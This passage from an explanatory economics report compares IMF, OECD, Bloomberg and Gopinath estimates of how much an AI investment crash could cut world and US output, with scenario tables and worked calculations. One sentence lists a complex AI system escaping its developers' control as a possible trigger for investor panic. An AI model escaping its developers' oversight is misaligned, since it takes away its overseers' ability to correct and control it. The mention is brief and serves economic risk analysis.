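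If shortages hold the boom back, companies spend as much money on AI as planned, but Asian hardware makers can't keep up and prices rise sharply. If prices rose by a quarter, for example, $100 million would buy only as much equipment as $80 million did before. The productivity gains arrive late, and world output is only 0.2 percent above baseline by 2029. More expensive imports raise US inflation by 0.4 points by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises its policy rate by about 70 basis points. That is a fairly ordinary response, since a central bank that raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation would raise it by 60 basis points.

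Shortages could also lead to a crash. Higher interest rates and expensive chips would reduce AI companies' profits, and investors might lose patience before the productivity gains appeared.

| Scenario | World output compared with baseline | Inflation and interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI pays off quickly | +0.6% by 2029, nearly +1% in the long run | Inflation stays moderate |
| Shortages hold the boom back | +0.2% by 2029 | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028, US policy rate about 70 basis points higher |
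| Investors lose confidence | −1.1% by 2028 | Not reported |

The loss in the downturn is nearly twice as large as the best gain and comes a year earlier. But the IMF gave no probabilities, so the table doesn't show whether AI is more likely to help or hurt the world economy over the next few years.

### How disappointment becomes lost output

In the modelled downturn, AI raises productivity less than expected or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped. Investors reassess the technology sector, US share prices fall by 20 percent, and raising money becomes much harder. US investment falls, Asian exporters lose orders, and the dollar weakens. News reports don't give the size of the investment cut, the rise in spreads or the fall in the dollar.

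IMF staff also considered other triggers for a loss of confidence in AI, according to 凤凰AI研究院, including a complex system escaping its developers' control and someone using AI for a devastating cyberattack. Georgieva's list is similar. In these cases, shares could crash even if AI were extremely capable. The 1.1 percent loss might then be a poor estimate, because companies could still become more productive while investors were selling.

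A crash could also come too early. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva said that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later. She thought expectations of AI were too high, and worried that people would pull out if it didn't raise productivity at once. Roughly the same thing happened with the internet: investors lost fortunes in 2000–02, but the technology still transformed the economy.

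Igan told Yicai that the investment boom would reverse in China and parts of Asia as well as the United States, and that shareholders would lose wealth. Stress in the stock market might also spread to government bonds, and countries that have gained nothing from AI would then pay more to borrow.

A weaker dollar would shift some of the loss from the United States to its trading partners and to foreign owners of US shares. Countries and companies with debts in dollars would find them easier to repay. A fall in the dollar is a plausible assumption for a crash that begins with US technology companies, but it isn't certain. In 2008, the dollar rose because investors everywhere wanted safe assets, even though the crisis had started in the United States.

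The 20 percent fall in US shares could happen in different ways. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told reporters that a correction might at first be limited to technology companies. Investors have so far distinguished well between industries, and shares outside AI have had a mixed year. If AI companies make up 40 percent of the market and all other shares hold steady, AI shares would have to halve for the whole market to fall by 20 percent. Vamvakidis expected other shares to follow eventually, because much of the economy's strength depends on AI investment and on spending by people who own AI shares. Investors were also taking a lot of risk, so he thought spreads could widen as they cut back, according to Yicai.

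### Which countries lose most?

In the IMF's scenario, the United States loses 1.8 percent of its output by 2028, and the Asian economies at the centre of the AI supply chain lose 1.7 percent. Asia's loss is large because its boom has been strong. In September 2026, Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier and Japan's were about 20 percent higher, according to figures from the data company CEIC cited by 凤凰AI研究院.

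The US loss could cause a recession if it came quickly. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent in 2027, according to the Associated Press. Losing 1.8 percent of output that year would reduce growth to about 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent recession threshold that IMF staff used in April. If the same loss were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would lower growth by about 0.9 points a year, and the economy would keep growing.

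Countries outside the AI industry would lose a good deal too. The United States accounts for 14.5 percent of world output at purchasing power parity, so its loss lowers world output by

0.145 × 1.8 = 0.26 percent.

Other countries must therefore lose about 1 percent on average for the world total to reach 1.1. If the Asian group made up a quarter of world output, which it might with China included, the rest would still lose about 0.7 percent. Countries with little AI industry would then lose more on average than the whole world does in the January estimate.

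To get some idea of where shareholders would be hit first, IMF staff looked at each stock market's *beta*, which measures how strongly it moves with AI shares worldwide. A market with a beta of 0.5 typically falls by 5 percent when AI shares fall by 10 percent. The advanced Asian markets have high betas, so they might fall most. The euro area, the United Kingdom and most emerging markets have lower betas, and most betas fell during 2026. But investors in low-beta markets bought many more shares in the US technology giants between 2022 and 2026. A British pension fund, for example, could lose money on those shares even if London's stock market barely moved.

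### Would governments and central banks help?

Vamvakidis warned that governments and central banks could do less than in earlier crises. Governments have little room to spend more or cut taxes, and he expected central banks to focus on inflation unless the shock itself pushed prices down. The IMF forecasts that consumer prices worldwide will still rise by 4.1 percent in 2027.

News reports don't describe how central banks respond in the downturn scenario. In GIMF, the model behind Scenario A, central banks normally soften the loss by cutting interest rates. If IMF staff assumed normal cuts and central banks actually cut less, the loss would be larger than 1.1 percent. If staff assumed smaller cuts, that would be one reason the loss is larger than in the January estimate.

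Georgieva returned to this problem on 6 November, the day after technology shares had fallen sharply around the world. Investors feared that the Democrats, who had just won the US midterm elections, would regulate AI more strictly and slow data centre construction. She said central banks should take a weaker AI boom into account when deciding how to fight inflation. She did not repeat the IMF's estimates, according to Posttoday (2026), a Thai news outlet.

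During that sell-off, investors bought bonds for safety. If they bought mostly government bonds, as usually happens, governments could borrow more cheaply while shares were falling. Igan is concerned about a worse kind of crash, in which the stress might spread to government bonds and investors would sell them as well as shares.

### 1.1 percent, 1.3 points and another 0.4

Journalists have attributed three different figures for world losses to the October report. The 1.1 percent figure is a difference in the *level* of output. Igan described it as the difference between world activity in 2028 and the baseline forecast, and Posttoday reports it the same way. This reading also fits the box, where the IMF charts its scenarios' effect on the level of GDP.

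凤凰AI研究院 reports that the *growth rate* in 2028 would fall by up to 1.3 points. The table shows when the two numbers could both be right. It uses the IMF's forecast of 3.4 percent growth in 2027 and assumes 3.2 percent for 2028. In every row except the baseline, output in 2028 is 1.1 percent below baseline.

| Path | Output compared with baseline in 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Change in 2028 growth |
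|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 3.4% | 3.2% | – |
| The whole loss comes in 2027 | −1.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0 |
| Half the loss comes each year | −0.55% | 2.8% | 2.6% | −0.6 points |
| The whole loss comes in 2028 | 0 | 3.4% | 2.1% | −1.1 points |
| The boom continues in 2027, then ends | +0.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.3 points |

Growth can fall by 1.3 points in 2028 only if output is slightly above baseline the year before. This is possible because the baseline assumes that demand for AI will moderate, so a boom that lasted through 2027 would push output above it. But none of the news reports describes such a path.

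The choice of weights might explain part of the gap instead. At market exchange rates, the United States makes up 26 percent of world output, so its large loss counts for more, and the world loss rises from 1.1 to about 1.2 percent. Someone may also have mistaken a change in the level of output for a change in its growth.

Yicai complicates matters with another set of numbers from the October WEO. In its report on the IMF's press briefing, an unwinding of AI investment lowers world GDP by up to 0.4 points by 2028, investment by up to 1.3 and consumption by up to 0.6. These can't all be percentage changes for the same year. Investment is roughly a quarter of world output and household consumption more than half, so the falls in these two alone would lower output by at least

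0.25 × 1.3 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.66 percent.

The numbers may be the largest losses in different years. The October 0.4 might also cover only the direct effect of lower AI investment, without the added effects of the stock market and credit. That would be somewhat more than the 0.2 to 0.3 percent that IMF staff estimated in April for an investment slump. In either case, the October 0.4 is unrelated to the January figure.

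The 1.1 percent figure is the most reliable of these numbers because a senior IMF economist gave it in an interview and explained what it measures. The 1.3-point figure may also be correct, but comparing it with the January figure would be wrong without knowing how the IMF calculated it.

### Why is the loss larger than in January?

| | January figure | Downturn scenario of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
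| Trigger | Lenders and investors become cautious | AI productivity or profits disappoint, and investors lose confidence |
| Direct cut to AI investment | No | Apparently yes, size not reported |
| Fall in US share prices | "Modest", size not printed | 20% |
| Credit | Spreads up by 50 basis points in advanced economies and China and 100 in other emerging markets | Much tighter, size not reported |
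| Dollar | No separate shock | Weakens, size not reported |
| Horizon | 2026, the first year | By 2028 |
| Loss of world output | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Loss of US output | About 0.4%, by inference | 1.8% |

The IMF's April 2026 scenario is the best clue to the cause of the 0.7-point difference. It has the same 20 percent fall in US shares and a similar total loss, and IMF staff published the effect of each layer.

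| Layer | January figure | April 2026 scenario | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower share prices and tighter credit | 0.4% | 0.6–0.7% | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Direct cut to technology investment | None | 0.2–0.3% | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Higher government bond yields | None | 0.3% | 0.3 points |
| Total | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8 points |

In April, a larger financial shock explained about a third of the difference from January, and two added channels explained the rest. The same may be true of the October downturn, but only if IMF staff again included higher bond yields. They may have left them out, because the October box has a separate scenario for commodity and bond markets. Without bond yields, the April layers add up to a loss of 0.8 to 1.0 percent, which leaves 0.1 to 0.3 points of the October loss unexplained.

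The later date is one possible explanation, because shareholders take time to cut their spending. If US shares fell by 20 percent early in 2027, an estimate for 2028 might include about 0.08 points of lost world output that a first-year estimate would leave out.

There would also be more AI investment to lose. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. If 60 percent of AI investment goes on imports, a 30 percent cut would lower US output by 0.43 percent at that rate of spending, compared with 0.26 percent at the 2026 rate.

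Losses from missing productivity gains would also accumulate. When AI pays off quickly, it raises productivity by roughly 0.1 percent a year in the first five years. If the baseline included a gain of that size and it never came, output would be about 0.2 percent lower after two years. The January figure does not include this loss.

But the loss can also be smaller at a later date. After two years, lenders may be less nervous, central banks may have cut interest rates, and builders who lost work on data centres may have found other projects. In the April scenario, world output was already 1.2 percent lower in 2026, the first year, so a 2028 figure may include some recovery. Readers would need the 2027 figure to know.

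The timing of the losses also affects how much worse the downturn modelled in October is than January's. If it began in 2027 and did the same damage each year, growth would be about 0.55 points lower in both years, not much more than January's 0.4. If the whole loss came in the first year, the cut to that year's growth would be nearly three times January's estimate.

The earlier worked examples, a 20 percent fall in US shares and a 30 percent cut in AI investment, together make up about three quarters of the 1.8 percent US loss but less than a third of the world's 1.1 percent loss. The rest has to come from tighter credit, falling stock markets outside the United States, and lower spending by people who lose their incomes. Although the scenario begins with AI, most of the world's loss seems to depend on how lenders and investors everywhere react.

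The two scenarios also use different baselines. IMF staff compared the January scenario with their October 2025 forecast, made before the war on Iran and before AI spending grew so much. They compared the October 2026 scenario with a forecast in which AI demand already moderates, so the 1.1 percent doesn't include the effect of a mild slowdown in AI investment. The same crash would be a larger loss compared with a forecast in which the boom continued at its 2026 pace.

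## How do other forecasters' estimates compare?

Most other forecasters estimate larger losses than the IMF did in January, mainly because they assume a worse crash. Bloomberg estimates that a 20 percent fall in US shares, with tighter credit and a pause in data-centre building, would reduce world output by 1.3 percent in the first year. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would take 2 points off US growth. The estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is closer to the IMF's. Its economists think that a share crash and persistently expensive energy would together take 0.7 points off world growth in 2027.

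### Gopinath's $35 trillion crash

Gopinath, by then at Harvard, published her estimate in The Economist in October 2025, the same week as the IMF report that contains Scenario A. She was worried about how many people now own US shares. American households had put much more of their money into the stock market over the previous 15 years. Foreigners, especially Europeans, had also bought US shares and had gained from the strong dollar.

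Ara's *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025) estimates that if US shares fell as far as they did in the dot-com crash, American households would lose over $20 trillion, or about 70 percent of US GDP in 2024. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20 percent of the rest of the world's GDP. In the dot-com crash, they lost about $2 trillion, or $4 trillion in today's money, which was less than 10 percent of the rest of the world's GDP at the time.

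Gopinath did not give the fall as a percentage in the article, but her dollar figures imply a little under 40 percent. Spoken Goods' *The Indicator from Planet Money*, a summary of a podcast about her estimate, puts it at 50 to 60 percent over two years. American households owned about $51 trillion of shares and funds in mid-2025, so a loss of $20 trillion is a fall of 39 percent. The foreign loss of $15 trillion is 37 percent of the $41 trillion that Gopinath later gave for foreign holdings. It would be 75 percent of the $19.9 trillion of US equities that the US Treasury counts as foreign-owned, which can't be right. Her total is probably higher than the Treasury's because she also counts foreign companies' stakes in their US subsidiaries.

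She then estimated how much less Americans would spend. Consumption growth would drop by 3.5 points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Americans spent about $20 trillion in 2024, roughly as much as they would lose in the crash, so the implied wealth effect is

(0.035 × $20 trillion) / $20 trillion = 3.5 cents per dollar lost.

That is close to the 3 cents used earlier for a 20 percent fall, so Gopinath's estimate of a large loss does not depend on assuming that shareholders panic.

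The last step, from consumption to GDP, is less clear. Consumption makes up nearly 70 percent of US output, so a 3.5 percent cut should lower GDP by about 2.4 percent. Gopinath's figure of 2 points may be lower because Americans would also buy fewer imports. In *The Third Wave*, a speech to an Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026, Gopinath (2026) put the loss at 2.5 points and said it would mean a recession "just purely coming from a wealth shock". The increase from 2 to 2.5 points could reflect a bigger stock market or a different treatment of imports.

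Gopinath also argued that the dollar and government spending, which softened earlier crashes, might not help this time. The dollar has tended to rise in a crisis, which reduces foreign shareholders' losses in their own currencies. But in 2025 it fell even though higher tariffs and government borrowing should have strengthened it, and foreign investors increasingly paid to protect themselves against further falls. Government spending might not help because US government debt is now much larger relative to the economy than it was after the dot-com crash.

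In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), she said the dot-com bust was a closer parallel than the 2008 crisis, because the danger lies in technology companies that may never earn enough to justify their share prices. She does not expect a repeat of 2008, when losses on housing loans crippled the banks. US household debt has fallen from 97 percent of GDP in 2007 to 67 percent, and banks are in better shape.

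### Why is her loss so much larger than the IMF's?

A loss of 2 points looks five times as large as the January figure, but it applies to the United States alone. Using the IMF's usual weights, it lowers world output by

0.145 × 2 = 0.29 percent.

Even the 2.5 points from her 2026 speech come to only 0.36 percent of world output. Foreign shareholders would also spend less. A cut of 1 cent for each dollar they lost would total $150 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of world output. The fall in household spending in her crash would therefore be enough to reduce world output by about as much as the whole January scenario. Tighter credit and lower investment would reduce it further.

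Gopinath also assumes a much bigger crash, which gives a large US loss without any change in borrowing costs. If the "modest decline" in Scenario A was 10 percent, her method would give a US loss of about 0.5 percent and a world loss of 0.07 percent. The IMF economists got a world loss of 0.4 percent from a small fall in share prices because they also raised borrowing costs in every region.

If her 40 percent crash in US shares replaced the modest decline in Scenario A and spreads still rose by 50 basis points, the world loss would increase from 0.4 to roughly 0.6 percent, before counting foreign shareholders' losses. In practice, spreads would surely rise by more than that in such a crash.

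Others have made the same comparison with the dot-com crash and found smaller US losses. The Economist calculated that a comparable fall would reduce American households' net worth by 8 percent and their spending by 1.6 percent of GDP, according to a reprint in The Nightly, *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*. It thought this would be enough to cause a US recession.

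Econbrowser checked Gopinath's estimate by assuming that stocks fall 26 percent, as the US market did between the last quarter of 2000 and the last quarter of 2001. American households would lose $13.3 trillion. Even if they cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar lost, which is a strong wealth effect, consumption would fall by only about 3 percent, spread over several years. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure the dot-com crash. The S&P 500 fell 49 percent from peak to trough, so a forecaster who counts the whole slump starts with nearly twice the fall that Econbrowser used.

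### Estimates for the world economy

In December 2025, the OECD (2025) described the possible effects of an AI crash but gave no figures for them. It said falling technology shares could drag down the whole market, AI companies might have to write down their assets, and data-centre investment could weaken or stop.

Six months later, the OECD (2026) published a scenario that includes a market crash, though it is mainly about the war in the Middle East. In the scenario, energy shortages last well into 2027, oil and gas prices rise by a further 50 percent, and share prices fall by 15 percent. The premium that companies pay for risky investment rises by 75 basis points in advanced economies and 100 in poorer ones, and the term premium on government bonds rises by 50 basis points. Households save an extra 1 percent of their income. The OECD used NiGEM, a model of the world economy maintained by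 Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research.

World growth falls by 0.7 points in 2026 and 1.3 points in 2027, compared with a forecast in which the energy shortage ends sooner. By late 2027, business investment is almost 5 percent lower. The financial shocks are somewhat larger than those in Scenario A, but the OECD did not report their effect separately from that of energy.

In December 2026, the OECD warned of a downside scenario in which expensive energy and an AI-driven share crash together lower world growth by 0.7 points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026). Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* (2026) reports that the OECD is also concerned about slow adoption of AI at work. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, stressed that the downside scenario was not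 the central forecast, which is for growth of 3.3 percent in both years.

Growth in the OECD's scenario would therefore be 2.6 percent in 2027 and 2.7 percent in 2028, leaving output about 1.3 percent below baseline by the end of the period. That is only slightly more than the 1.1 percent loss the IMF estimated in October for an AI downturn without an energy shock. If energy causes a large part of the OECD's loss, the OECD must either expect an AI crash to do less damage than the IMF does or have assumed a smaller crash.

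The Bloomberg estimate is the most useful comparison because it leaves out energy. Ana Galvao, an analyst at Bloomberg, told Yicai that her team simulated a 20 percent fall in US shares, a sharp rise in uncertainty, wider credit spreads and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. In the simulation, world GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth almost stops. If the US economy would otherwise have grown by about 2.3 percent, as the IMF forecasts for 2027, GDP in other countries must be about 1 percent lower on average to produce the world total. Most of the lost output is outside the United States, as in the IMF's simulation.

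The table compares these estimates with the January figure. For estimates that cover only US households, the last column shows how much the US loss would lower world output, based on the IMF's usual weights.

| Estimate | Fall in share prices | Direct cut to AI investment | Interest rates and budgets | Method | Period | US loss | World loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | "Modest" | None | Central banks respond, automatic stabilisers work | GIMF | 2026 | About 0.4%, by inference | 0.4% |
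| Gopinath, October 2025 | Dot-com scale, just under 40% by inference | None | Not included | Wealth effect | Not stated | 2 points of growth | 0.3%, converted |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | Dot-com scale | None | Not included | Wealth effect | Not stated | 2.5 points | 0.4%, converted |
| The Economist | Dot-com scale | None | Not included | Rule of thumb for spending | Not stated | 1.6% of GDP | 0.2%, converted |
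| OECD, June 2026 | 15% | None | Policy rates rise by 50–75 basis points in most economies, automatic stabilisers work | NiGEM | 2026 and 2027 | Not reported | 0.7 points, then 1.3, including energy |
| OECD, December 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 2027 and 2028 | Not reported | 0.7 points, then 0.6, including energy |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | 20% | Temporary halt | Not reported | Simulation | First year | Growth close to zero | 1.3% |

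### Disappointment in longer-term studies

Economists who study AI's long-term effects have paid less attention to a crash. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) mentions concerns about a share bubble, but in all three of its scenarios AI raises productivity growth above the baseline of 0.8 percent a year. On these assumptions, if AI added nothing to productivity, the world would stay on the baseline, with no loss from falling share prices or abandoned data centres.

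In the World Bank's review of earlier research, cautious economists expect AI to add about 0.07 points a year to US productivity growth, and optimists expect about 1 point. Over ten years, the cautious estimate would make the economy 0.7 percent more productive, and the optimistic one about 10 percent. Investors who bought shares at prices based on the optimistic estimate would have good reason to sell if the cautious one proved right.

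AI might also disappoint investors while the technology improves quickly. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), describes two five-year scenarios that economists and AI experts discussed at a workshop in December 2025. Both assume rapid technical progress, but in one, regulation, a lack of infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold back adoption. The note warns that share prices may move before the economic gains arrive.

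### The case that 0.4 percent is too low

One reason to expect a larger loss is that share prices could fall much further than the IMF assumed, and the estimates in the table support this. Bloomberg's estimate of 1.3 percent is close to the IMF's own April estimate of 1.2 percent, and both assume a 20 percent fall in US shares and a cut in technology investment. The two aren't fully independent, since forecasters read each other's work and may choose similar shocks. But they make 0.4 percent look much too low for a crash of that size with an investment slump.

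Critics of the figure can also point out that governments and central banks have less room to respond to a crash. According to Gopinath, US federal debt has risen from about 40 percent of GDP before the 2008 crisis to 108 percent. She also notes that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 1.75 points before the dot-com bust, and that a surprise increase could cause another crash. By December 2026, the OECD expected the Fed to raise rates by a quarter of a point that month and again early in 2027, according to Yicai. Those increases would not be a surprise if investors also expected them, but the forecast suggests that the Fed was far from wanting to cut rates.

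The table doesn't show how much weaker policy support would add to the loss. The OECD's June scenario comes closest to showing this, because policy rates rise while share prices fall. But central banks in that scenario are reacting to an energy shock, and an AI crash alone would probably slow inflation and let them cut rates later. The lack of policy support is a more convincing reason to expect a longer downturn than to expect a much larger loss in the first year.

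Contagion could do the most damage and is the hardest part to estimate. The OECD noted in 2025 that AI companies borrow through bonds, private loans and securities backed by commercial mortgages. An investor who owns all three may seem diversified but could lose money on all of them at once. The OECD also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in advanced AI chips grows by 49 percent a year. At that rate, if a lender accepted $100 million of new chips as collateral, the same computing power would cost only about $45 million two years later.

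Galvao told Yicai that the loss could exceed 1.3 percent if the crash disrupted the banks. Gopinath is more worried about investment funds, which disclose less than banks do, and about what would happen if investors stopped treating US government debt as safe. These dangers make a loss well above 1.3 percent possible, but none of the estimates in the table quantifies them, so it is unclear how likely such a loss is.

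### The case that 0.4 percent is about right, or even too high

Optimists point to AI companies' large profits, which make a 40 percent fall less likely. That is a fair objection to treating Gopinath's crash as a forecast. But the profits would have little effect on the loss if such a crash did occur, because a shareholder who loses $10,000 cuts spending about as much whether or not the company is profitable. Gopinath also doubts that the profits will last. She thinks AI will be a great technology, but that competition is too fierce for all the companies to earn enough to justify their share prices.

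The Economist may understate the harm that an investment slump would do to the United States. It expects the fall in consumer spending to "dwarf" the effect of lower AI investment because so much of the equipment is imported. But Marieke Blom, chief economist at ING, like Knightley, attributed about a third of US growth to AI investment, according to GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*. That third is nearly 0.8 points, half of The Economist's estimated loss from lower consumer spending.

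Imports don't reduce the loss for the world as a whole, but the direct effect of lower AI investment is fairly small. If companies stopped building data centres for three months and did not catch up later in the year, AI investment would be a quarter lower that year and, on the earlier estimates, world output would fall by about 0.14 percent at market exchange rates. That is about a tenth of Bloomberg's 1.3 percent, so Bloomberg's result seems to depend mostly on share prices, credit and uncertainty.

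The loss could also arrive slowly enough for central banks to respond. Econbrowser spreads the fall in consumption over several years. If a third of Gopinath's 2-point loss came in the first year, US growth would drop by about 0.7 points. That would give the Federal Reserve time to cut rates before the rest arrived, if inflation allowed. In the same article, as reprinted by the Bunbury Herald, The Economist also argues that a recession caused by falling share prices need not be deep, since the one after the dot-com crash was shallow.

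The best evidence for a modest loss is the OECD's December scenario. It combines expensive energy with a share crash, yet lowers world growth by only 0.7 points in the first year, about half the loss Bloomberg estimates for a crash alone. If energy accounted for 0.3 points of that, the crash would account for 0.4 points, the same as the IMF's January estimate. That split is only an illustration, because news reports don't give the effect of each shock. They don't give the size of the fall in share prices either. The OECD's result would be consistent with Bloomberg's if the scenario assumed a 10 percent fall, but the two would disagree considerably about the damage from a crash if it assumed 20 percent.
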